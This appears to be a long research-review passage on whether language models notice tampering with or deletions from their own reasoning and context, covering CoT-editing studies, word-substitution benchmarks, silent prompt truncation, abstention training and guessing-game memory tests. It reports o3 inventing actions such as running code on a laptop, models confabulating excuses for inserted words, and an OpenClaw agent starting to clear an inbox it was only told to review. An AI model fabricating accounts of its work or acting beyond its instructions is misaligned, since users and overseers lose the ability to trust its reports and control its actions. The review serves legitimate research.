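Editing a model's cache takes special access, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can change the text it has already written and let it continue. A model can usually predict its own writing more easily than text written by others, so it might notice a change there more easily than a missing line in an old poem. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether models notice such changes. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) added, removed and reworded steps in models' reasoning. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced a common word in models' answers while the models were writing them.

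In an earlier, informal study, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on a set of math problems. They published the study in November 2025 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, as *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. According to Napa and colleagues, the models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to notice one that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

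Researchers often edit a model's chain of thought to find out whether the final answer depends on it, and developers may want to shorten the reasoning or remove a step that could lead to unsafe output. If the model notices the edit, it may change its behavior, and the researchers would then be measuring its reaction to noticing as well as the answer's dependence on the reasoning.

### Changes to the chain of thought

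Napa and colleagues used four open-weight reasoning models from different developers: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The questions were 198 on graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), 200 on a range of academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), and the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME).

In three tests, a model first answered each question normally. The researchers then either changed its chain of thought or left it alone, and put it back into the model's turn as if the model had just written it.

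| Test | Changes | The model's task |
|---|---|---|
| Finished reasoning | Insert an irrelevant step, delete the second half, or substitute another model's reasoning on the same question | Decide whether anyone modified the reasoning |
| Half-finished reasoning | Insert an irrelevant step, paraphrase the text, or substitute another model's reasoning | Continue the reasoning, answer the question, and decide whether anyone modified the earlier part |
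| Locating the change | Insert, delete or paraphrase a single step | Identify the changed step, knowing that there is one and what kind of change it is |

In the first two tests, Napa and colleagues changed a random half of the chains of thought. The instructions told the model that someone had access to its chain of thought and might or might not have modified it. A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" is right about 50 percent of the time. A model that flags 30 percent of the changed chains and 10 percent of the intact ones is right 60 percent of the time.

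On finished reasoning, the models generally scored modestly above 50 percent, often not by a statistically significant margin. They did better on the competition problems than on the other two sets, and better at detecting the irrelevant step than at detecting the other changes. No model was consistently the best.

The non-significant results rule out a strong ability to detect changes, but not a weak one. A score has to reach about 57 percent on 200 questions, or about 68 percent on 30 problems, before it differs clearly from chance.

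The most surprising result is that with the second half of the reasoning deleted, most scores on the science and general questions were not significantly better than chance. One reason may be that the remaining half is exactly what the model had written by that point, so the only clue is that the reasoning stops there. Reasoning models also tend to reach an answer and then keep checking it, so reasoning without its second half can look finished. This would fit the better scores on the competition problems, where a model is less likely to have an answer by the halfway point, but Napa and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

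When the models judged half-finished reasoning while continuing it, their scores were usually similar to those for finished reasoning or lower, and some were below 50 percent. Napa and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions less well inside a chain of thought than in a final answer. If so, some of the models may have detected signs of a change that they didn't report.

In early trials, the researchers also left out the warning. The models then made no comment on the missing half or the substituted reasoning. Detection was at chance because the models treated changed and intact chains the same way, saying nothing about either, and not because they were guessing. The researchers dropped this condition from the rest of the study, although it was their closest test to ordinary use, where nobody tells a model to look for missing text.

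### Finding the changed step

In the third test, the models were told that exactly one step had changed and whether it was an insertion, a deletion or a paraphrase. On the MMLU-Pro questions, their accuracy at locating an inserted step ranged from 42.5 percent (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5 percent (Qwen3-235B). For a deleted or paraphrased step, every model scored in the low single digits. Picking a step at random from a chain of 50 would be right 2 percent of the time, so the models may have been doing little more than guessing.

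The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest and its effect on the climate. In a geometry problem or a question about Korean history, it is as conspicuous as the Harry Potter lines in AbsenceBench. To check how much that mattered, Napa and colleagues had a model write a new sentence for each question, one that was on topic but didn't follow from the previous step. They tried these sentences only in the test with half-finished reasoning, where accuracy fell below 50 percent for all the models. This suggests that the models had mainly been noticing that the original sentence was irrelevant, since an insertion that stayed on topic was about as hard to notice as the other changes.

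(Scores well below 50 percent are odd in a balanced test, since a model that never flags anything gets 50. Either the models flagged intact reasoning more often than altered reasoning, or some replies lacked the verdict line that the scoring program looked for.)

A few deletions left a visible trace. On one econometrics question, Kimi K2.5 had gone through the answer options in order, and the researchers removed its step on option H. Kimi correctly reported that the reasoning jumped from G to I. A number missing from an evenly spaced sequence gives the same kind of clue. Most reasoning isn't a list, so a step can disappear without breaking a pattern. A missing step may also be one the model never wrote, since people and models both leave out steps that seem obvious.

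The scoring may have made deletions look slightly harder to find than they are. The scorer, a small model called GPT-4o-mini, compared the removed text with the passage the tested model had named, without seeing that model's explanation or the rest of the chain. A tested model can quote an inserted sentence word for word, but it has to describe a deleted step. If it instead quotes the steps on either side of the gap, the scorer could mark a correct location as wrong. This is unlikely to have happened often enough to explain the difference between 89.5 percent and low single digits.

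### A model's own reasoning and another model's

Napa and colleagues also tested whether models have special knowledge of their own reasoning. They repeated the first test with chains of thought that a different model had written about the same questions, and either inserted the irrelevant step or deleted the second half. They told the model in the instructions that another model had written the reasoning.

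If a model can use information about its own habits, it should detect edits better in its own chains of thought than in those of a model with different habits. For example, if it always checks its arithmetic before answering, a missing check could be evidence of a deletion. A model that relies on general clues, such as an off-topic sentence or an argument without a conclusion, should do equally well on both.

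The models did about equally well on their own reasoning and on other models' reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored higher on other models' reasoning, but none of the differences was significant. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning rather than knowledge of themselves.

That is the most natural reading, but the comparison couldn't have detected a small advantage. With 200 questions in each condition, two scores near 50 percent have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant. And if a model can barely detect changes in either condition, it has little detection ability for self-knowledge to improve.

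The substitution test gives more direct evidence. The researchers replaced the model's entire reasoning with another model's, so recognizing its own style would have been enough to solve the task. Here too, the models mostly scored close to chance. In the paper's two examples of Qwen3-235B detecting a replacement, it relied on a contradiction between the reasoning and the question. In one, the reasoning attached the wrong letters to three of the answer options. In the other, the reasoning correctly concluded that a physical theory was "not renormalizable" but then chose the option that called it renormalizable. Both errors could have arisen if the other model had seen the options in a different order. Anyone could have found them by comparing the reasoning with the question, whether or not they had written the reasoning.

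### Replacing every "the"

Napa and colleagues required models to give a verdict, whereas Cetoli watched how models reacted while answering an easy question, such as how many days are in a week.

The model always chooses the most probable token as it writes its answer. Whenever it writes "the", a program replaces the word with an unrelated one, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model computes its next token from the altered text. The program makes the same replacement at every "the" in that answer, up to a limit of 256 tokens. It doesn't change the user's question.

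Cetoli paired each of 100 questions with each of 100 everyday objects and with the phrase "Mandela effect", the popular name for a false memory that many people share. That made 10,100 trials for each of 19 open-weight models, which ranged from about 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. When judging the replies, Cetoli left out the roughly 6 percent of trials in which the model never wrote "the".

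To measure the internal effect, Cetoli took the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement and subtracted the average surprisal of a normal answer to the same question. The replacement word was excluded because the model hadn't generated it. Since the model always wrote its most probable token, the difference measures how much less confident it became about its next words. For instance, if the probability of the most probable token falls from 0.9 to 0.7, its surprisal rises from 0.15 to 0.51 bits.

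Average surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.09 to 0.78 bits per token. (Cetoli gives the figures in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also rose in every model.

A panel of three models, all of them also among the 19 tested, then read each reply, knowing which word had replaced "the", and decided by majority vote which of four descriptions applied. More than one could apply to the same reply:

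- The reply remarked that a word was strange or out of place. Depending on the model, this happened in 1 to 46 percent of replies.
- The reply still gave the correct answer (12 to 48 percent).
- The reply became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word (62 to 97 percent).
- The reply stated that one word had taken the place of another. This was true of at most 1.3 percent of replies for any model, and of fewer than 0.1 percent overall.

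The table gives the results for seven of the models, starting with the largest rise in surprisal.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (bits per token) | Remarks on the odd word | Still gives the correct answer | Becomes incoherent or fixated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 13% | 12% | 97% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.58 | 3% | 28% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.55 | 14% | 32% | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.43 | 1% | 48% | 62% |
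| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.26 | 46% | 48% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.23 | 45% | 38% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.09 | 1% | 36% | 79% |

Across all 19 models, the correlation between the size of the internal disturbance and how often a model remarked on the word is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The models with the largest disturbance were not the ones that remarked on the word most often. Model size didn't predict the remarks either. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning remarked on the word somewhat more often than closely related models without that training, at 42 percent versus 33 percent in one pair and 5 percent versus 3 percent in another. But Qwen2.5-14B, which has no such training, was one of the two models that remarked on it most often.

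When a reply did mention the odd word, it usually gave a harmless but false explanation. Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered a question about the number of days in a week, and the program then replaced its next "the" with "rowboat". The model continued, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" Gemma 3 27B attributed "scarf" to its own attempt to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B treated "doormat" as a typo in the user's question, which didn't contain the word.

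Even the rare replies that counted as recognizing a substitution are doubtful. In one, Qwen2.5-72B was listing the days of the week when "hammock" appeared at the start of the list. It wrote that "hammock" was a typo and should be replaced with Sunday. This reply suggests a correction but doesn't show that the model recognized that a word had already been replaced. In another, Qwen2.5-14B described a replacement but located it in the user's question.

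### What the measurements can support

The surprisal figures probably overstate the effect of the replacements. The word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, which tends to be harder to predict than the average word in a short factual answer, so the eight tokens after a "the" may have above-average surprisal even without a replacement. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough test would compare the same text with and without the replacement, but chose the simpler baseline partly for speed. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the larger rises, but it might explain the rise of 0.09 bits.

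The share of incoherent replies is also hard to interpret, because an answer with "scarf" in place of every "the" reads as incoherent whatever the model does, and the judges may have counted that against it. The replacements also interfered with any explanation. A model that tried to write "the word should be" produced "scarf word should be". The program left "the" unchanged directly after a quotation mark so that models could still name the missing word, but much of the surrounding sentence remained garbled.

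These problems don't affect the main contrast, which is that a replacement nearly always changed how a model continued, but the model almost never gave the right reason. Some models repaired the damage without explaining it. When "canoe" appeared at the start of an answer about Australia's capital, Gemma 4 31B first wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to "Canberra". In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, open-weight models also usually recovered from changes to their own chains of thought, although early changes did more harm. A model's final answer, whether correct or incoherent, therefore doesn't show whether the model noticed the change or knew what had happened.

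### A disturbance is not yet knowledge of tampering

The rise in surprisal doesn't show that some part of the model knows about the replacement and fails to mention it. The model computes its next token from input that includes the replacement word, so the word almost certainly changed its predictions. A user's typo, a rare name or a sudden change of subject can disturb predictions in the same way, even though nobody has tampered with the text.

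A model also could not know directly that a single word had been replaced. If it had picked "rowboat" itself, through an extremely unlikely random choice, its input would be the same as after the program's replacement, and by the identical-input argument so would its internal state. The model's only evidence of a replacement is that "rowboat" was very improbable at that point.

A model could infer from repeated improbable words in its own answer that the text has been altered. One strange word might be a slip, but a model that always writes its most probable token would not write "rowboat" six times where "the" was more probable. The best explanation is that something is changing its output. To show that a model represents this change internally, a researcher would need to find an activation pattern that appears when improbable words turn up in the model's own answer, but not when equally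 improbable words turn up in the user's message. Cetoli recorded only token probabilities, so this remains untested.

This also makes the failure to report substitutions seem less strange. Most odd words in ordinary text are typos or slips, so a model that calls a substituted word a typo has made a reasonable but wrong guess. Qwen's rowboat excuse is worse because it includes a specific intention ("That's all!") without evidence. It fits the definition of confabulation, since the reply contains no sign of doubt.

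A model has even less evidence of a deletion than of a replacement. After a replacement, the foreign word stays in the text and the model can attend to it at every later token, yet most models still rarely remarked on it. A model can't attend to a deleted word. If a program deleted the last "the" instead of replacing it, the model would have the same input it had one token earlier and would write "the" again, with no disturbance.

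A deletion can leave evidence only if some text after the gap remains, as when Napa and colleagues removed one step from the middle of a chain. The next step was then somewhat out of place. But the model had written that step itself, on the same subject and in the same style, so it probably fitted the remaining text far better than "rowboat" fits an answer about the days of the week. Neither study measured surprisal after a deletion, so Cetoli's finding that all 19 models registered the change can't be applied to missing text, where the disturbance may often be too small to matter.

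### Frontier models

Neither study tested leading commercial models such as Claude, Gemini or the main GPT series. Napa and colleagues say the companies' APIs don't let outsiders insert text into a model's chain of thought, and they suspect these models are the most likely to detect changes. Cetoli's method needs control over every token, and the experiment used only models that fit on a single 48 GB graphics card, some of them compressed. The leading models of 2026 may do considerably better than the ones tested.

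Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They avoided the restriction by inserting text into a model's visible answers and earlier messages. They asked each model about harmless preferences, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions it always answered the same way. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, let the model continue, and asked whether all of the earlier text was its own.

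Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an unaltered text, which makes this result clearer than most of Napa and colleagues'. Some models detected substantially more when they had room to reason and a fuller explanation of what to look for. Warning a model before it answered also increased detection, but it led to more false alarms.

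As in Cetoli's experiment, a model's behavior often didn't match its report. When the inserted text was an earlier message or a piece of reasoning, in about a quarter of all cases Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but still said afterwards that the text was its own. Behavior and report also seem to depend on different things, since a mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

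Napa and colleagues' conclusion about self-knowledge calls for caution because style affects detection. Anthropic's models were much more likely to detect inserted reasoning after a different model had reworded it, which suggests that they notice whether a text sounds like them. But superficial clues also affected their answers. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and its answers changed substantially when Wang and colleagues removed them. On coding tasks, the newer Opus 4.6 denied having written almost everything, including most of its own successful work. This would have looked like excellent detection if the test had not included the model's own transcripts as a control.

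Frontier models also seldom mentioned altered text unprompted. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced a message in an ordinary conversation and asked each of 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replaced message, and they did so rarely.

In all of these tests, the context contained text the model hadn't written. Nobody appears to have published a test of deletion, in which a frontier model reads its own earlier reply with a paragraph missing. Such a test would need no special access, because a developer's program can leave out any part of the conversation it sends. The model would have neither of the two clues that mattered most in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because a missing paragraph has no style and states no preference.

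## Text cut off without notice: missing premises, partial files and discarded reasoning

An arithmetic problem with a missing number may no longer have a single answer. A model can discover this by trying to solve the problem, even without the original text or a marker at the gap, whereas a paragraph missing from an essay may leave no such clue. Reasoning models often do discover that the problem lacks a single answer, but give one anyway. When software shortens a long prompt or drops a model's earlier reasoning, the model must also detect the gap from the remaining text, usually with a weaker clue.

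### An arithmetic problem with its premise deleted

Suppose a problem says that a bakery sold 12 boxes of muffins, that each box held 6 muffins, and that each muffin cost $2. The bakery took in 12 × 6 × 2 = $144. Now delete the sentence about the size of the boxes. With n muffins in a box, the takings are

12 × n × 2 = 24n dollars

which is $96 for boxes of four, $144 for boxes of six and $288 for boxes of twelve. Nothing in the remaining text favors one of these.

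*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable only if its text supports exactly one valid answer. By that standard "$144" is unsupported, even though it matches the answer to the original problem. A model might detect the missing information and still fail to abstain. For example, it might write in its chain of thought that the problem doesn't give the size of a box, add that muffins often come in sixes, and answer $144.

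A model can notice that a question lacks information without being able to tell that someone removed it. The input would be the same if a careless teacher had written the shortened problem. If the deleted sentence had given the bakery's address instead, the problem would still have one answer, and solving it would not reveal that text was missing.

### Detecting the problem and answering anyway

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues measured how often reasoning models do this, using two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Some questions, mostly mathematical, had a premise removed. Others came from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer, and covered history, math, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. Both sources also include intact questions. Another model read each chain of thought and judged whether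 the reasoning model had recognized that information was missing. The researchers separately recorded whether the reasoning model abstained in its final answer.

| Percent of questions | Qwen: detects | Qwen: abstains | Qwen: correct on intact questions | DeepSeek: detects | DeepSeek: abstains | DeepSeek: correct on intact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
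| Prompt to check for missing information | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |

The original Qwen model recognized the missing information in 52.9 percent of the questions but abstained in only 21.1 percent. In the other 31.8 percent it saw the problem and answered regardless. These cases make up about 40 percent of its unsupported answers, and the equivalent figure for DeepSeek is about a third. Most of the unsupported answers therefore came from models that never mentioned the problem at all. (This arithmetic assumes that a model abstains only after detecting something. Five annotators checked 200 abstentions and found that this was true of every one.)

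The premise-deleted questions come from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), which found a similar pattern. Reasoning models often noticed the missing premise early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant, and they wrote two to four times as much as on intact questions. Models without a reasoning mode identified the problem quickly and gave shorter replies. The increase in length was smaller in Gu and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek averaged about 1,700 tokens on intact questions and 2,600 on incomplete ones, and Qwen's average hardly changed, though the two sets contain different questions.

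Gu and colleagues then tried to train the habit away. Plain reinforcement learning rewarded a model for abstaining on incomplete questions and for answering intact ones correctly, and penalized it for abstaining on intact ones. This roughly tripled the rate of abstention. (How often the trained Qwen still answered after detecting a problem is unclear. The paper's results table puts its detection rate at 69.4 percent and the text puts it at 77.8, so the share is either 6 or 14 percent of questions.)

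Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict before it starts solving. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether that is enough, and concludes either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers consistent with the verdict. After this training, both models abstained in over 99 percent of the cases where they detected a problem, and their replies to incomplete questions shrank to about 350 tokens.

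That 99 percent is partly a result of the format, which leaves a model little room to give a verdict and then not act on it. Detecting the problem is harder, and the trained Qwen did no better at it than Qwen with a simple prompt (72.9 percent against 72.8). The trained models also became too cautious, declining to answer 5 to 8 percent of the intact questions. The prompt is more useful to someone who can't retrain a model, because it raised Qwen's abstention from 21.1 to 65.8 percent and lowered its performance on intact questions by only 3.5 points.

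Gu and colleagues also looked for a sign of the missing premise in the models' token probabilities. Average entropy on incomplete questions was 0.36 for the original model and 0.63 after training with Judge-Then-Solve, with the highest values around words about the missing information. They conclude that the method preserves uncertainty that the original model had lost. But the trained model writes a short audit where the original wrote a long calculation, so the increase may come from the change in what the model is writing about.

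Learning to abstain doesn't seem to have hurt the models on hard problems. After plain reinforcement learning, Qwen solved 391 of 450 competition-style problems within eight attempts, compared with 389 before, and its solutions were about a fifth shorter.

### Local servers that shorten the prompt

It is easy to check whether the bakery problem is missing a number, because every number is needed to solve it. When software cuts a long document, the remaining text may not show that anything is missing.

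Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models on a user's own computer, is the best-known example. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on the program, Ollama drops the oldest messages from a prompt that is too long, keeps the system prompt where it can, and runs the model on the rest without returning an error. It records the cut in its server log, but the log isn't part of the model's input and most users don't read it.

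The limit can be far lower than the model's own. Ollama's default was 2,048 tokens until version 0.6.7 raised it to 4,096, as tidely noted in *ollama* when updating another program to match. Ollama's *Context length* now bases the default on the computer's graphics memory, giving about 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 up to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that. It recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents and coding tools, about 16 times the default on a machine with little graphics memory. Ollama's FAQ still gives a flat default of 4,096.

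The clearest demonstration is *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, a report by a user named giocomai. The user sent Llama 3.2 a long text followed by a request for the text's first ten words. The model answered incorrectly, but it answered correctly when given the same text and request with a larger context window. A log line in the report shows that Ollama cut a prompt from 8,923 tokens to 2,048, a loss of 77 percent. The system prompt had told the model to respond with the first ten words of the input it received, so if it gave the first ten words of the remaining text, it followed the instruction exactly.

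When input is cut off, users often wrongly think the model is ignoring their instructions. In *Odd response dependent on file size*, a user found that a model gave the same kind of reply to a long file whether asked to summarize it or redact personal information. The log showed that Ollama had cut the input from 2,390 tokens to 2,048, and the user concluded that the instruction never reached the model.

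Another user, mark-andrews (2025), in *Long prompts and/or system prompts being clipped or ignored when using chat_ollama*, gave Llama 3.3 about 1,500 words of instructions for grading an essay of about 2,000 words. The model seemed to ignore the instructions and respond only to the essay's reference list. GPT-4o did well with the same material, but this comparison can't isolate the cause because both the model and the software changed. A maintainer then built a simpler test that asked for the essay's title, and traced the problem to Ollama.

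*Ollama chat responds with information about similarly named people from the internet* describes the case closest to confabulation. A user of the genealogy program Gramps Web asked when a particular relative was born. The log from December 2024 shows that Ollama removed two messages, leaving the model with only the question. According to the thread's title, the model responded with information about people with similar names. It should have abstained whether or not it could tell that messages were missing, because a question about a private person doesn't by itself contain the information needed to answer it.

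In that case the program assembling the prompt had its own limit, 50,000 characters by default, while Ollama counted tokens. A reply in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* describes a similar mismatch in RagFlow, a program for searching documents. Even if a user set a limit of 8,192 tokens in RagFlow, Ollama still applied its default of 4,096.

The logs establish that Ollama discarded text, and giocomai's comparison shows that this caused a wrong answer. The evidence about the models' behavior is weaker. Neither giocomai nor mark-andrews quotes a model claiming to have read the whole text. The models answered as if the text they had were complete, which is usually a reasonable assumption. When users blame truncation for an invented fact, as in the genealogy thread, they are probably right. But a small model might have invented the same fact with the records in its context, and only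 repeating the test with a larger window would show whether truncation was the cause.

### Errors, notices and partial files

Developers choose whether their software cuts text without notice. The server in llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, rejects a prompt that exceeds the context window. Its developers changed the form of the rejection in *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length*, and remarked that all other such programs return an error of this kind, though Ollama is an exception. By default, the agent harness OpenClaw sets Ollama's context limit itself so that Ollama doesn't silently fall back to 4,096 tokens.

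Coding agents often have to show a model only part of a file. Codex and Claude Code now attach notices to these partial files, which gives the model a reason to open the rest. Without a notice, a file cut off at the end of a function can look complete.

Search systems make the loss harder to see. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an optional API setting that breaks documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the lowest-ranked ones until the input fits. The sentences near a cut may all look normal, because whole documents disappear. If a user then asks whether any document mentions a certain clause, the model may well answer "no" when it should say that it can't tell. Min and colleagues found this error to be common with partial records.

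### o3 and the laptop

Software can also remove text that the user never saw, such as the reasoning that led to a short reply. The model's context window then contains the earlier reply but not the reasoning.

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month, and found that it reported actions it had not taken. In an example from *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025), a short news item, o3 wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer, although the tools it can use do not include a laptop.

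One of Transluce's hypotheses was that o3 no longer had access to its earlier reasoning. In that case, when a user asks how the model arrived at a number, its input contains the number and a question that assumes there was a method, but not the reasoning itself. The model can reply that it has no record of the method, or it can describe a plausible one. People who post calculations online often ran them on a laptop, so "I ran it on my laptop" is a likely continuation.

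This explains why o3 might be unable to give a true account, but not why it gave a false one instead of abstaining. It also can't explain a false claim in a first reply, before the software has removed anything.

o3 also invented things when it had no earlier reasoning to lose. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, it hallucinated in response to 33 percent of the questions, compared with 16 percent for o1 and 14.8 percent for o3-mini, two earlier reasoning models. The smaller o4-mini reached 48 percent. These are errors about other people, so they are only indirect evidence about o3's accounts of its own actions. In a collection of complaints by the blogger thezvi, in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, one user describes o3 slipping fabricated information into email drafts, which again doesn't require any lost reasoning.

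Training is a plausible common cause. OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can sometimes gain reward by guessing but never by saying "I don't know". Gu and colleagues had to add a reward for abstaining before their models abstained reliably. OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used for o3, so this explanation is an inference. o3 may also have learned during training to describe code it had run, and kept making such claims when it couldn't run any.

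These explanations are compatible. Removing the reasoning takes away evidence that might have corrected the model, and training affects what the model does without that evidence. To measure how much each contributes, a researcher could ask the same model about its earlier work with and without that reasoning in context. The closest published experiments use guessing games.

### A secret number that nobody chose

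Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, asked 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without revealing it. The researchers themselves wrote the reply in which the model says it has thought of one. In 200 separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, and they did the same for every number up to 10.

If pᵢ is the share of "yes" answers for the number i, a player who really picks a number and answers honestly should satisfy

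p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ = 1

A person who picks 7 half the time and 3 the other half would have p₇ = p₃ = 0.5 and zeros elsewhere.

The sum was exactly 0 for seven of the models and below 0.05 for four more. These models answered "no" to nearly every number, although one of the ten had to be right if they had chosen a number. When a model said "yes", the number was most often 7. DeepSeek-R1's sum was 0.64, so a long chain of thought before each answer didn't produce a consistent choice.

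A few models had sums close to 1, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and one version of GPT-4o at 1.085. This doesn't show they had a number in mind, because a model that answers "yes" at random to a tenth of the questions would also get a sum of 1. GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when Huang and colleagues used a range of three numbers and 0.08 when they used twenty, so the result for ten looks like a coincidence.

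Nothing was missing from these conversations, because the model never had a turn in which to choose a number and the scripted reply was false. But the input looks the same as it would if the model had chosen a number in reasoning that the software then removed.

In another of their tests, the user asks the model to think of four numbers, then to duplicate, move and remove some of them over many turns, again with scripted replies. At the end the model must name the last remaining number and one it set aside earlier, which the rules guarantee are equal. DeepSeek-R1 gave matching numbers in all 150 trials. It could reason before its final answer, so it could make up four numbers then and work through the steps, which gives a consistent answer about a choice it never made. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 failed most of the trials by "incorrectly assuming" that the necessary numbers were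 missing. GPT-4.1 gave the better answer if the question is whether a model notices missing text, because the numbers were in fact missing from its input.

### Hangman with the reasoning kept and removed

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) let models choose the secret in two games. In Hangman, the model picks a word and tells the player where each guessed letter occurs. In the second game, it plays a patient with a secret illness and answers a medical student's questions about symptoms.

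After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they named a different candidate and asked whether it was the secret. All five candidates fitted everything said so far, and one was the revealed secret. A model passed if it said "yes" only to the secret it had revealed and had not given it away earlier. The researchers played 50 games for each combination of model and method.

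| Games passed (percent) | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, reasoning removed | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, short private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness, reasoning removed | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness, reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Illness, short private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

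Keeping the reasoning raised the Hangman scores from 12 percent or less to at least 82 percent. The models were the same and so were the rules, so removing the reasoning must have caused most of the failures. (Qwen3-32B did badly at the illness game with every method. When its reasoning was removed, it often gave the illness away.)

Baldelli and colleagues prove that such failures are unavoidable, using a version of the identical-input argument. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "planet" and "placed", and the player asks about N. An honest host must answer "yes" for one word and "no" for the other, but a model given only the public conversation has the same input in both cases.

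Without the secret, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B usually denied all the candidates, as most models did in the number game. GPT-OSS-120B did the same in the illness game, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words.

On November 25, 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with three commercial chatbots, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the word contained an A. All three also kept playing, and none replied that it no longer had a word. Gemini's reasoning summaries show that it chose "galaxy" in the first turn, then reasoned from "jungle" in the second and answered that there was no A. GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning, so it may never have picked a word.

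The researchers then asked each model to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere it could see, and to admit it if not. All three admitted that it wasn't. Because the question strongly prompted that answer, the result shows that the models could give a correct account when asked, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed by themselves. The researchers also ran only one short demonstration per product.

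The Hangman results make Transluce's hypothesis about o3 more credible, since they show that a model can lose track of its own decision and continue confidently. They don't show how often lost reasoning leads a model to claim an action it never took. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test o3 or ask any model how it had worked something out.

### What providers do with earlier reasoning

Standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns, according to Baldelli and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's documentation as of November 2025. But Anthropic's API now keeps it by default for most newer models. A user can't assume that a model has access to its earlier reasoning, even if the chat window displays a summary of it.

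In the two games, keeping the full reasoning took up about ten times as much room as the other methods of storing information. The private note in the table takes less room. The model rewrites a short text after each turn, and the harness adds it to the next input without showing it to the user. The notes were typically under 100 tokens, and for GPT-OSS-120B they worked better than the full reasoning in both games. Four existing memory systems passed at most 14 percent of the Hangman games, because they saved what the player and the model had said, which didn't include the secret.

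## Instructions lost in compaction: the deleted inbox and the tests that followed

In the guessing games, the software dropped a decision the model had made. Compaction can also drop a rule the user set, which matters more when the agent can act on the user's email. In February 2026, an agent began clearing out an inbox that its owner had told it only to review.

### The inbox incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and calendar. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she gave it another. She told it to look through this inbox too and suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same workflow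 had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

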